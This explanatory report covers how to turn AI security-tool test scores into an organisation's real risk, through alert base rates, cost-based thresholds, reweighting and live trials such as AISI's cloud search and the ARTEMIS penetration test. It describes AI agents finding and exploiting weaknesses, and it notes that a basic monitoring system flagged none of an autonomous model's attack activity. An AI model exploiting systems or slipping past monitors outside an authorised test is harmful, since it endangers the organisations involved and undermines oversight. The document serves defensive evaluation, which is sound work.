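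Finally, the example assumes that every attack triggers an alert and that analysts have time to read every alert. Many teams don't have that time. *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск* (Antipov, 2026) cites a Vectra AI survey of 1,450 security specialists in which 63% of alerts went unhandled. Vectra AI sells detection software and relied on people's own estimates, so the exact figure is doubtful. Suppose a team can read only a third of its alerts and picks them at random. If it catches 90% of the attacks in that third, it misses 70% of all attacks. Reading only the alerts the model flags would cut this to 3%, provided the team has time for all of them. This policy would be a large improvement for that team, even though it more than triples the misses of a team that reads everything.

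### Why there is often no fixed procedure to test

These calculations need a team that uses the model consistently. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports that this is unusual. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, surveyed 444 people who work in security monitoring or operations. Of these, 36% said that AI or machine learning was a defined part of their SOC's operations, and another 43% said that they used such tools outside any defined workflow. In the previous year's survey, 40% used AI without making it a defined part of operations (Crowley, *How to Implement an AI Security Operations Center*).

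SANS (2026) summarises the result as 79% "of SOCs", but the percentage is of people surveyed, and several may work in the same SOC. "AI or ML tools" also covers older software that doesn't use language models. Crowley says that most users work without consistent checks on the output. That may well be true, but the published question covers only whether AI is a defined part of operations, and a team with no official workflow may still check everything carefully.

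The survey shows that many test results have no obvious counterpart in practice. In Microsoft's trial, every member of the Aware group saw one verdict per email, in the same place, with the same information about its accuracy. In a SOC without a defined workflow, one analyst may ask a chatbot about every alert, another only about the confusing ones, and a third may decide first and then ask for a second opinion. That order could matter a lot. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which people relied less on an AI's advice when they had to decide before seeing it.

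A company in this position can't look up its miss rate in the example above. If half its analysts read every alert and the other half close those the model labels harmless, the rate is about 2%, but the company won't know that unless it records what each analyst does.

A company could measure how the model's verdicts affect its analysts by placing test attacks in the normal queue, showing a false "harmless" verdict on half of them and no verdict on the rest. About 40 attacks in each half would usually be enough to detect a difference as large as the one in Microsoft's trial. Checking a random sample of closed alerts is easier but much less informative, because real attacks are rare. If a company closes 10,000 alerts a month and 10 of them are attacks, a 5% sample would contain one attack every two months on average.

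## From a test score to an organisation's risk

To estimate the harm from mistakes by its model and analysts, a company needs to know how often they make mistakes, how many of its alerts are real attacks, what kinds of alert it receives and how much damage an attack would do. Test designers choose the mix of cases in a test, and a company's own mix may be very different.

### How the base rate changes the meaning of a score

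In SIR-Bench, the set of replayed cloud incidents, 475 of the 794 cases are attacks. The agent that Begimher and colleagues tested flagged 461 of the attacks and 85 harmless alerts, so about 84% of the alerts it flagged were real attacks.

Suppose a company uses the same agent on 10,000 alerts, of which 100 are attacks. If the agent's detection and false alarm rates stay the same, it catches 97 attacks. It also wrongly flags 26.6% of the 9,900 harmless alerts, or about 2,630. Under 4% of the flagged alerts are now real attacks, even though the agent is exactly as good as it was in the test. The general formula is

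share of flagged alerts that are real = (detection rate × base rate) / (detection rate × base rate + false alarm rate × (1 - base rate)).

| Base rate | Flagged alerts that are real attacks | Dismissed alerts that are attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (SIR-Bench) | 84% | 5.6% |
| 12% | 33% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 3.6% | 0.04% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.004% |

As attacks become rarer, a larger share of the agent's warnings are false and a larger share of its "harmless" verdicts are correct. At a base rate of 1%, its false alarm rate would have to fall from 26.6% to about 1% for half of its warnings to be real.

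A 60% base rate may be realistic for a team that sees only cases that earlier filters have flagged. But in Microsoft's phishing trial, experts judged only 12% of the emails that employees had reported as suspicious to be malicious. A company should therefore measure the base rate at the point where the model would work. Its count will probably be too low, because it can include only the attacks that somebody discovered.

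### Costs and the choice of threshold

Begimher and colleagues combine the agent's two rates into one score that weights detecting attacks nine times as heavily as dismissing harmless alerts. The agent scores 0.942, compared with about 0.86 for human analysts. This score doesn't depend on the base rate, so it would still be 0.942 in the company's queue, where the agent raises 27 false alarms for every attack it catches.

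One reason given for the weighting is that a false alarm wastes time but does no direct harm to security. This is reasonable when there are 85 false alarms, but less convincing when analysts have to find 97 attacks among 2,630 false alarms, because they may run out of time or stop taking the warnings seriously.

A company can choose better by putting a cost on each kind of mistake. Suppose it can set a model to flag alerts more or less readily. At the cautious setting, the model has the agent's measured rates. At the middle setting, it detects 90% of attacks and flags 5% of harmless alerts, and at the strict setting, it detects 70% and flags 1%. Each wasted investigation takes half an hour and costs $50. The last three columns give the total cost of mistakes on the 10,000 alerts for three possible costs of a missed attack.

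| Setting | Attacks missed | False alarms | $500 per missed attack | $5,000 per missed attack | $50,000 per missed attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 3 | 2,630 | $133,000 | $146,500 | $281,500 |
| Middle | 10 | 495 | $29,750 | $74,750 | $524,750 |
| Strict | 30 | 99 | $19,950 | $154,950 | $1,504,950 |

The strict setting is cheapest if a missed attack costs $500, the middle one if it costs $5,000 and the cautious one if it costs $50,000. The cautious setting becomes cheaper than the middle one only when a missed attack costs more than about $15,000. With SIR-Bench's mix of cases, that threshold would be about $100. A developer who used the right costs but the test's mix of cases could therefore choose a bad setting for the company.

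The same problem affects models that give probabilities. If a missed attack costs $5,000, the company should investigate any alert with at least a 1% chance of being an attack. But a model adjusted to SIR-Bench's mix would give a 60% probability of attack to an alert with no useful information, because 60% of the test cases are attacks. In the company's queue, the same alert has a 1% chance of being an attack.

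These calculations leave out the limit on analysts' time. With the cautious setting, analysts would waste about 1,300 hours on investigations. If the 10,000 alerts arrive each month, that would keep about eight people busy full-time. A team of three can't use this setting, however much a missed attack costs, unless it hires more people or skips some of the warnings.

The cost of a missed attack is also much harder to estimate than the cost of half an hour's work. Some missed attacks do no damage, a few could close the company, and others trigger a later alert that gives analysts another chance. The company doesn't need an exact figure, though, because in this example any cost between about $1,000 and $15,000 leads to the middle setting.

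### Adjusting a score for the mix of alerts

A model's false alarm rate is an average over different types of alert, so it depends on how common each type is. In SIR-Bench, the agent dismissed 61.0% of harmless alerts about repeated password guessing (brute force) and 82.7% of those about misconfiguration. A company can estimate its own rate by multiplying the model's false alarm rate for each type by that type's share of the company's alerts and adding the results.

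| Company's harmless alerts | Calculation | Share dismissed | False alarms from 9,900 harmless alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% brute force, 20% misconfiguration | 0.8 × 61.0% + 0.2 × 82.7% | 65.3% | about 3,430 |
| 20% brute force, 80% misconfiguration | 0.2 × 61.0% + 0.8 × 82.7% | 78.4% | about 2,140 |

The two companies would have very different workloads with the same agent. Each would also need to reweight the detection rate separately, using its own mix of attacks, because most of a company's alerts might be harmless ones about password guessing while most of its real attacks exploit misconfigured storage.

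Reweighting can make a result look more precise than it is. The 61.0% comes from only 59 harmless cases, so its margin of error from chance alone is about 12 percentage points either way. The first company's estimate of 65.3% therefore has a margin of about 10 points. The true margins are probably wider, because many of the cases are variations on the same incidents. Running the agent ten times on each case, as Begimher and colleagues did, doesn't solve this, because the cases stay the same.

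The method also can't estimate the agent's performance on alert types that the test left out. Phishing, for example, is not a category in SIR-Bench. If 30% of the first company's harmless alerts were about phishing and the other 70% were of types the test covers, the agent's overall dismissal rate could be anywhere from 46% (if it dismissed none of the phishing alerts) to 76% (if it dismissed all of them).

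### When reweighting fails

Reweighting assumes that the agent performs equally well on a given type of alert in the test and in the company. This may be false even if both use the same name for the type. For example, suppose the agent dismisses 90% of harmless password alerts when the logs identify the person who made the attempts, but only 30% when they don't. If the logs identify the person in half of these alerts in the test, the agent dismisses 60% overall. In a company where the logs identify the person in only a fifth of them, it would dismiss 42%. Reweighting by type would predict 60%, while reweighting by whether the logs identify the person would correctly predict 42%.

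Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, formalise this problem, which they call transportability. They ask when researchers can use an experiment in one population to work out a treatment's effect in another. In their main example, researchers measure a treatment's effect on each age group in Los Angeles and want to know its average effect in New York, where people are older. If people of the same age respond the same way in both cities, the researchers can average the Los Angeles effects, weighting each age group by its share of New York's population. This is the same calculation as reweighting a model's score by type of alert.

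The calculation can go wrong if the researchers record language skill instead of age. Skill doesn't affect how people respond to the treatment, but it is related to age, which does. New Yorkers might have different skills because they are older, or because they acquire those skills at a different age. Reweighting by skill may be appropriate in the first case, but it would cause an error in the second if the cities had the same mix of ages. Pearl and Bareinboim show that researchers can't tell which explanation is right from data on skill alone.

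An alert's type can be a similarly imperfect stand-in. If a company's monitoring software labels every failed login "brute force", but the test uses that label only for hundreds of failures in a row, the company will seem to have far more brute-force alerts than the test. Reweighting will then give too much weight to the agent's poor result on those alerts.

Pearl and Bareinboim also show that the simple formula fails when the treatment changes the characteristic used for reweighting. This could easily happen in a security team. If a model reduces the work of handling alerts, the team may switch on monitoring rules it had found too noisy. The mix of alerts the team measured before buying the model would then be out of date.

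Pearl and Bareinboim's method requires researchers to draw a diagram of what causes what and to mark every process that might differ between the two populations. If every process might differ, the experiment can't help. They complain that researchers prefer to list threats to a result rather than state the assumptions that would justify using it elsewhere. A company can follow their advice without a diagram by writing down what it assumes is the same as in the test, such as which logs exist and what the labels mean, and then checking a sample of its own alerts.

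### Why attacker capability is not the same as risk

A company can count its own alerts, but it knows much less about the people who might attack it. Tests on simulated networks don't show how many attackers will use AI, whom they will attack or how much damage they will do.

In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue that researchers often treat a model's success on a hacking test as direct evidence of risk. A full assessment has to identify a danger and estimate its frequency and consequences. Such a test identifies a danger and provides part of the evidence on frequency. Frequency also depends on whether attackers adopt the technology. Lukošiūtė and Swanda expect them to do so if it lowers their costs, lets them attack many targets at once, requires little expertise or helps them evade defences. Consequences depend on who the attackers are,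 whether the technology makes new kinds of attack possible and whether it lets more people attack.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing. Language models could write convincing phishing emails by 2023, but the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in reported phishing that year. Another group that counts phishing attacks recorded a sudden drop after a service offering free website addresses closed. They infer that writing the emails was probably not what limited the attackers. If so, testing how well models write phishing emails would reveal little about the number of attacks.

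Lukošiūtė and Swanda also wrote 100 technical questions that an attacker might ask a chatbot. Three models, all long out of date, answered at least 90% of them and gave correct answers to between 33% and 55%. The researchers still judged the risk only moderate, because the help mostly sped up familiar techniques and was of little use to complete beginners.

Attackers have adopted AI much more widely since then. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports that the proportion of malicious emails written by AI had doubled by mid-to-late 2024, and that malware made with AI's help was common by 2026. In November 2026, Britain's NCSC reported a further rise in AI-assisted attacks.

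These events make it harder to keep relying on the judgement that the risk was only moderate, but they fit the argument behind it quite well. The attackers in the NCSC's report used cheap, easily available tools to speed up familiar attacks, and Lukošiūtė and Swanda gave low cost and easy access as two of the reasons for adoption. The email figure is also compatible with their view of phishing, because attackers may have used AI to replace human writers without sending more emails.

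The strongest objection, which Lukošiūtė and Swanda discuss themselves, is that broad capability tests are useful as an early warning because nobody can reliably predict which abilities attackers will adopt. They reply that researchers still have to set priorities. But capability scores were rising quickly well before the NCSC reported the increase in attacks, and a company that had waited for evidence of adoption would have had less time to prepare.

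A company can't easily measure attackers' adoption of AI even now. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* looked for data on how many AI-enabled attacks targeted financial organisations with at least 1,000 employees, and how many of those attacks led to data breaches. It found no public source with complete figures for any year.

### What a successful attack costs the attacker

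Capability results are more useful for predicting adoption when evaluators also report costs, as Lukošiūtė and Swanda recommend. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes measuring the expected cost of each success. If attackers can keep trying, this is roughly the cost of an attempt divided by its chance of success. A model that succeeds in 80% of attempts at $800 each costs $1,000 per success, while one that succeeds in 10% at $50 each costs $500. A criminal might prefer the second model despite its lower score, unless the failed attempts would alert the target.

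A score can also understate what attackers will achieve, because they can improve the system around a model after the test. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* that hacking suits this kind of improvement, because attackers have a financial incentive and can easily check whether an attempt worked.

AI developers have put some of these ideas into their safety rules. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) reports that the developer Magic set its threshold at a tenfold reduction in the cost of attacks, while an early OpenAI framework used a doubling of attackers' productivity. xAI defined catastrophic misuse as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Only xAI's definition measures harm, and to tell whether a model was likely to cause that much, a developer would need a way to estimate deaths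 or financial damage from test results.

### Turning benchmark scores into probabilities

Researchers have tried to link test scores to risk by asking experts what a score implies. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) studied the step of an attack on a large company in which a criminal group creates and installs malicious software. They told experts that the group had a 25% chance of success without AI. They then described five tasks of increasing difficulty from Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and asked for each task how likely the group would be to succeed with a model that could solve it.

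The experts estimated that the models of the time raised the chance to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest tasks would raise it to 40–65%. Only seven people answered all the questions, and the researchers excluded two of these people for misunderstanding what they were asked to do. For the hardest task, the other five gave final estimates of 38%, 38%, 70%, 70% and 75%.

The gap between 38% and 70% reflects a disagreement between two discussion groups. The group with the higher estimates thought many criminals lack technical skill, so a model that could solve the tasks would help them a lot. The other group thought the tasks were isolated puzzles and that real attacks are much messier. Both groups had the same information about the model, so they were disagreeing about how far its results transfer to real attacks, which more accurate scores on the same tasks would not have settled.

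The disagreement greatly affects estimates of harm. If nothing else about the attacks changed, raising the chance of success from 25% to 38% would increase expected losses by about half, and raising it to 75% would triple them.

### From probabilities to losses

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* extends this method to nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by powerful states. For each one, the researchers estimate

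expected yearly loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

The researchers estimated each factor without AI, then asked how it would change if attackers had a model with a given score on Cybench or on BountyBench, a set of real software weaknesses. Nine experts answered for ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. The researchers also used a language model, prompted to play five different experts, to produce estimates for all nine kinds of attack.

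With the best AI of late 2025, the estimated loss rose in seven of the nine cases. The two decreases, for espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies, are probably partly due to a flaw in the method. The language model often gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which left out rare, enormous losses. For example, if an attack usually costs $1 million but has a 5% chance of costing $50 million, its average cost is about $3.5 million. Leaving out the rare case lowers the estimate to $1 million, which looks like a large reduction in risk.

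For the one scenario that both the human experts and the language model assessed, the experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times the model's. The two agreed closely on probabilities, but the model's estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The researchers advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

Their calculation also treats the factors as independent. Suppose 10 or 100 attacks a year are equally likely, and each attack is equally likely to cost $1 million or $10 million. If the number of attacks and their cost are independent, the expected loss is about $300 million. If expensive attacks attract more criminals, so that the high numbers always occur together, it is about $500 million. A critic raises this problem in the discussion below *Quantitative AI risk assessment a starting point*, an article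 about the same project, and adds that defenders will spend more as losses grow. The critic would rather ask experts directly for the total loss. The researchers reply that experts find narrow questions easier and may have different situations in mind when they estimate a total. They hope to try both methods, which seems sensible because a large gap between the answers would show that the detailed model had left out something important.

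For simplicity, risk models often leave out defenders' use of AI. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) sets the benefit of this use to zero, which makes the estimated harm too high if AI also helps companies repair weaknesses. But it also assumes that AI adds only a fraction to the existing number of attacks, which could make the estimate too low if attacks no longer need people to run them.

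Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, asked about a single, much larger danger, the computer worm, which is malicious software that spreads between computers by itself. They estimate that the worst worm so far, NotPetya, caused about $10 billion of damage in 2017. They asked security experts and skilled forecasters to imagine a study showing that freely available AI let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers build the powerful tools that such a worm needs.

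| Estimate for 2026 | Median expert | Median forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage, given the imagined result | 41% | 15% |
| Increase over the chance without further AI progress | 3.5 times | 3 times |
| Expected loss from the first such worm without further AI progress | $2.4 billion | $990 million |
| 90% range for that loss | $470 million to $12 billion | $110 million to $7.8 billion |

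The two groups agree much more closely on the increase than on the chance itself. Level transfer therefore fails here while the ratio stays similar, although each survey had only 17 to 21 respondents. The estimates also went out of date quickly. The median expert expected AI to reach the imagined capability level in 2031, and the median forecaster expected it in 2029. Both groups answered before Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, and Halstead and Righetti now consider those dates too late.

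### Using a wide range in one company

None of these estimates is a forecast for a particular company. A worm that doubles the world's losses may hardly affect a company that installs updates within a day but could ruin one that takes three months.

A company can still use a range to see whether its decision depends on the uncertainty. For the company with a 5% yearly chance of a $200,000 ransomware attack, a control that halves the chance is worth up to $5,000 a year. If the company borrows the experts' range and assumes that AI multiplies its risk by between 1.5 and 3, the control is worth between $7,500 and $15,000 a year. The company should then buy the control at $6,000 a year and reject it at $20,000, whichever experts are right. At $10,000, the choice depends on which experts are right about transfer, and the company would learn more from finding out how attackers are breaking into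 similar businesses than from another benchmark score.

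## Trials on organisations' own systems

Several organisations have tried models on their own code, networks and alerts. These trials are the closest available check on whether scenario results carry over to real work. However, most had no scenario result to compare with, and most left out part of normal operations, such as real users or active defenders.

### The UK government's hackathons

The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) describes a month of weekly hackathons in which nine UK government organisations used leading AI models to search government code for security weaknesses. The Centre, a partnership between the NCSC and a government department, ran the hackathons because a high benchmark score doesn't necessarily mean a model can help find and fix real weaknesses. The code was already public, so the organisations could send it to AI companies with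 little extra checking.

Each team built its own tools. One passed the code through six model stages, each challenging the previous stage's output, and a person then checked every line of the result. Another ran ordinary scanning software first, then had models investigate what it flagged.

The teams reported 407 findings and spent £13,000 on tokens, or about £32 per finding. The most serious weaknesses could have let an outsider get past a login, read private data or run programs on government systems. Some findings were new, but departments already knew about others and had protected against them in other ways. The Centre says all the critical weaknesses have been fixed and that it found no evidence of anyone exploiting any of the 407.

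Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* says the government discovered and patched hundreds of vulnerabilities. The Centre's own account supports a weaker claim, because it doesn't say how many findings were new, exploitable or fixed. It also gives no count of false findings, although teams had to deal with them. A company with two security staff would find the method much less useful if the models had raised 2,000 warnings and people had rejected 1,593 of them than if the models had raised 450. The £32 figure excludes the cost of checking the warnings.

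People's time was the main limit on the work. The models produced possible findings far faster than people could check them, and each confirmed weakness still had to go through a department's normal repair process.

Earlier tests had shown that models can find weaknesses in prepared software, and the hackathons confirm that they can also find them in real government code. The share they found is unknown, because nobody knows how many weaknesses the code contained. The Centre also reports that many models scan code about equally well with a good set-up, though it gives no results for individual models. If so, small differences in benchmark scores should matter little to an organisation choosing a model for this job.

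In December 2026, iTnews' *UK says AI trial found more than 1300 security flaws* (2026) and The i Paper's *The 1,300 security flaws lurking in Whitehall* (2026) reported a larger total of more than 1,300 flaws across 18 departments. This averages about 72 per department, compared with 45 per organisation in the hackathons. The increase is hard to interpret unless both exercises searched similar amounts of code and counted flaws in the same way.

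### AISI's search of its own cloud platform

AISI ran a similar exercise on the cloud platform that its researchers use. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* (2026) describes two weeks of work on a staging copy, a separate version of the platform with no real users or data. The imagined attacker had an ordinary researcher's access and wanted other people's data or login details. AISI tried three methods:

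- a model read the platform's source code and listed problems;
- a model worked by itself inside the staging copy;
- a security researcher directed a model and approved each action.

Having the model read the code was the easiest method to set up, and it produced the most reports rated "high" or "critical". However, an experienced engineer found that many of these problems were less serious than the model's ratings or couldn't be exploited in practice. Some were deliberate design choices, and others had protection elsewhere in the code that the model hadn't checked. This method took the most human time because only AISI's most experienced engineers could sort the reports.

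This is useful evidence about risk assessment because people who knew a real system checked a model's severity ratings of it. The ratings were often too high, whereas the models that Pinto and colleagues tested on a supplier questionnaire gave lower ratings than people did. A company therefore shouldn't correct ratings from code reviews in the same way as ratings from questionnaires.

The other two methods both uncovered a misconfiguration that let an ordinary user access other people's work. Exploiting it took five steps, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found the attack for under £150 in tokens.

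AISI compares the skills involved to those it tests on simulated networks, and the simulated result seems to have carried over here. Models that could combine several steps on a simulated network also did so on a platform AISI had built for its own work. But this is only one platform, and AISI doesn't say how many attempts failed, so we can't compare success rates.

AISI's basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous model's activity as a security event, but a more advanced system detected some of it, including repeated attempts to obtain login details and unexpected network traffic.

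The models exploited flaws in a staging copy of AISI's platform, although AISI writes that they did so in its "live systems". AISI says that the copy has exactly the same defences as the real platform, but unusual activity may be easier to notice where there are no ordinary users, and analysts on the real platform would have other warnings to check. The exercise is therefore better evidence about the misconfiguration, which existed in both versions, than about whether AISI's staff would have caught an attacker.

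### ARTEMIS and ten professional testers

Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) make the clearest comparison between a benchmark and a live network in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*. They paid ten security professionals to look for weaknesses in a university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines. Several AI agents did the same job, including the researchers' own, ARTEMIS. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model assigns tasks to other models that work in parallel, and a final stage checks their findings.

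Each valid finding earned points for its technical difficulty and severity. The better of two versions of ARTEMIS scored 95.2 points and came second, behind a person who scored 111.4. Nine of its 11 findings were valid, and it would have come third on the number of valid findings alone.

Some of the agents also had scores on the hacking challenges in Cybench.

| Agent and model | Cybench | Points on the live network | Valid findings |
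|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 48.6% | 53.2 | 6 of 11 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 45.9% | 19.4 | 4 of 5 |
| CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 35% | 23.6 | 4 of 7 |

With the same model, ARTEMIS and CyAgent scored almost the same on Cybench, but ARTEMIS scored nearly three times as many points on the live network. Lin and colleagues explain that ARTEMIS helps a model plan and keep working for many hours, which matters much more on a large network than in a short puzzle, but doesn't give it more security knowledge. The two CyAgent versions also ranked in the opposite order on the live network, but each had only one live run, so chance could explain such a small difference.

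An organisation that used the Cybench scores to estimate the threat from GPT-5 would therefore have missed the effect of the software around the model. All the models in the study are now old, and newer ones would probably do much better. Newer models may also depend less on that software, so the threefold gap may now be smaller.

On the live network, eight of the ten professionals found a serious weakness that they could reach through a graphical interface, which ARTEMIS struggled to use. ARTEMIS also reported failed logins as successful because it misread the website's response. However, both versions of ARTEMIS broke into an old server that people gave up on when their browsers would not open its page.

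When the researchers gave the GPT-5 version hints about four weaknesses that ARTEMIS had missed, it found each one at least once. Its main difficulty was therefore noticing the weaknesses rather than exploiting them. Hints also raised scores on the imitation networks in AgentCyberRange, so those networks seem to reproduce this difficulty fairly well.

The ten professionals found 49 of the university's weaknesses between them, but none found more than 13, and most of the others were each found by only one or two people. More testers would probably have found more, so nobody can calculate what share of the total any tester found.

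The trial also provides little evidence about whether the university would have stopped an attacker, because its IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. In the paper's summary, the cost of "certain ARTEMIS variants" is given as $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. But the $18 version, which used GPT-5, scored lower than five of the ten people, and the version that came second cost $59 an hour.

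### Microsoft's measurements of live security work

Microsoft's study *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) compared 89 organisations that adopted Security Copilot, the company's AI assistant for defenders, with 88 similar ones that didn't. The models of that time are now out of date, but the method is still useful. Suppose the average time to resolve an incident falls from 100 minutes to 63 among adopters and from 100 to 90 among the others. Adopters now take 70% as long as the others, so the estimated saving associated with the assistant would be 30%.

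The real saving was also 30%, in the third month after adoption. An earlier laboratory experiment had found a 23% saving, so the laboratory result seems to have transferred quite well. But the published figures for live use are compatible with anything from almost no saving to about 50%. Organisations that bought the assistant may have hired more analysts at the same time. The study measured speed, so it can't show whether analysts reached the right verdicts.

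A more recent study, *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (Freitas and Gharib, 2026), does measure correctness. It describes an agent that examines security incidents for malicious activity that existing alerts missed. Freitas and Gharib tested the agent on ten complex incidents, hiding the alerts for one stage of each attack and checking whether it could recover the missing activity from other records. They also collected customers' grades for the alerts it raised in live use.

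| | Test with hidden alerts | Live use |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 10 incidents, used repeatedly | 1,088 alerts graded by 208 organisations |
| Model | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4.1 |
| Share of the agent's alerts that were correct | 97% | 80.1% |
| Share of the malicious activity it found | 66% | not measured |

The test result was 17 percentage points higher, but the live agent used an older model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of moving to live work. The mix of cases probably also contributed to the gap. Every incident in the test contained hidden malicious activity, which left few chances for a false alarm. In live use, the agent raised new alerts in only about 15% of the incidents it investigated.

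The missing figure in the table matters most to a company worried about missed attacks. Customers could grade only the alerts they received, so their grades don't cover attacks the agent missed. The customers who sent grades may also not be typical of the tens of thousands of organisations that use the agent.

### An assistant in a university's security team

*Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps in a Security Operations Center* (Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, 2026) describes an assistant that researchers built while working as analysts in a university SOC. Two of the researchers tested it on eight real alerts. Each handled some of the alerts, once by hand and once with the assistant. They report that the assistant cut the time by about 40%, though their published times add up to a 36% saving.

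The order made a large difference. The assistant seemed to save 56% of the time when the researchers worked by hand first, partly because they already knew the case by the time they used it, but only 4% when they used the assistant first. It is fairer to compare only the first attempt at each alert. These attempts took an average of 15.9 minutes by hand and 10.0 with the assistant, a saving of 37%, but the two averages come from different alerts, with only four in each group.

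The researchers then gave the assistant to experienced analysts. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* covers 108 cases from 2026 and puts the time saving for the three main users at 30 to 50%, close to the earlier result. However, nobody timed the analysts' work without the assistant, so this figure relies on their own estimates.

The earlier test did not show that analysts would hardly use the assistant at first. In the first four weeks, they used it for 1.4% of the team's cases. They wanted screenshots from the original security tools, as in their own reports, but the assistant gave the same information as text. After the researchers added screenshots, use rose to 48% of cases in the last four weeks. In the earlier test, the researchers had tried the assistant themselves, and they already knew where its text came from.

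Analysts reused at least some of the assistant's text in 91% of cases, but they kept its verdict in only 67%. It labelled 40 cases "uncertain", and analysts closed 26 of them as harmless. Fifteen of these were the same kind of alert, about a service that students often use on their own devices. The analysts knew this from experience, but the assistant had no record of it. A test built from the university's logs alone would also have left out this knowledge.

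Analysts had read the assistant's draft before deciding, so the 67% doesn't measure accuracy. They also chose which cases to give the assistant and may have kept the strangest ones for themselves.

Analysts elsewhere have used models mainly for tasks other than reaching verdicts, and a triage score is of little use to a team that only wants help with its reports. *LLMs in the SOC* (2025) examined 3,090 questions that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire asked GPT-4 during investigations in 2023 and 2024. According to *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, these analysts mostly wanted help interpreting technical records and improving their writing. In a 2026 study of 25 practitioners, *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, most valued models for repetitive work such as reporting but rejected them for detecting and analysing attacks.

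### Risk assessment for forestry machines

The trials described so far mostly involved finding weaknesses or investigating alerts. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Cybersecurity Risk Assessment* reports a trial closer to the written assessments that organisations make before anything has gone wrong. Twelve safety and security experts used a language model to assess self-driving forestry machines, as part of a real project with 52 partners. The project's documents were confidential, so the researchers ran a small model, Llama 2, on their own computers and gave it 33 documents to consult.

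Nine of the experts did not trust the model's complete risk assessment and said it left out information they expected, such as a description of the system. The figures for risk and possible damage also seemed arbitrary, often with no convincing reasoning to support them. A test that compares only the final numbers with experts' ratings could miss this problem, because a model can produce a plausible number from bad reasoning.

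Even so, ten of the twelve said they would use the model to support their work. Nine thought it would be useful for reviewing an assessment a person had already written, for example to find gaps. An organisation could therefore use a model to review assessments even if it would not use one to write them. However, the twelve gave these opinions after 10 to 15 minutes of use, and nobody checked whether the model's suggestions made an assessment more accurate.

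Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the study is weak evidence about what current models can do. But organisations still run smaller models locally to protect their data, as the university SOC did in 2026. They should look for test results for the model they will run, since the best commercial model may score much higher than theirs would.

### How to run a shadow trial

An organisation can run its own shadow trial instead of waiting for a study of a similar network. In a shadow trial, the model assesses the same live cases as the analysts, who work as usual without using its output. Before the trial starts, the organisation should fix the model version, the instructions and the records that the model can search. The model should receive only the evidence that was available when the alert arrived, since it could otherwise copy the answer from the analyst's closing note.

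Reviewers who haven't seen the model's output should decide the correct verdicts later, when more evidence may be available. Those who know the model's verdict may be drawn towards it, as analysts were in Microsoft's phishing trial. Ideally, the reviewers shouldn't know the original analyst's verdict either.

If the model and the analysts disagree about 400 of 10,000 alerts, reviewing those 400 would show whether the model or the analysts were right more often when they disagreed, but it would miss every attack that both had dismissed. The organisation should therefore also review a random sample of the other 9,600.

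Even a large sample may contain very few attacks. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* notes that analysts at large scale handle tens of thousands of alerts a day, of which a negligible fraction are real compromises. The organisation can add attacks to the sample by having its security staff carry out known, harmless imitations on its own systems. It can estimate the detection rate from the imitation attacks and the false alarm rate from ordinary alerts. Combining the two groups would give a misleading figure for the share of the model's warnings that are real, because that share depends on the number of attacks, which the organisation chose.

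Inserted attacks are still partly artificial, because staff may choose familiar methods and a model may recognise a common testing tool. But the surrounding evidence comes from the organisation itself, with the missing logs, wrong clocks and ordinary employee activity that earlier test scenarios mostly left out.

A shadow trial measures the model alone, because the analysts never see its verdicts. If the results are good, the organisation still needs a second stage in which some analysts work with the model and others without it.

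Organisations can rarely confirm whether the verdict of a supplier review was right, but a similar trial is possible where a technical inspection follows the questionnaire. The model could predict which of the supplier's answers are wrong, and the inspectors could check the answers without seeing its predictions.

### How many attacks a trial needs

If a model catches every attack in a trial, its true miss rate could still be well above zero. Suppose that it misses a share *p* of all attacks. Its chance of catching *n* attacks in a row is (1 - *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

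(1 - p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n.

If a model misses none of 300 attacks, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is about 1%. A model that missed more than 1% of attacks would have less than a 5% chance of catching all 300.

| Attacks in the trial, with no misses | Upper bound on the miss rate | Alerts needed if 1 in 100 is an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | 3,000 |
| 60 | about 5% | 6,000 |
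| 300 | about 1% | 30,000 |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | 300,000 |

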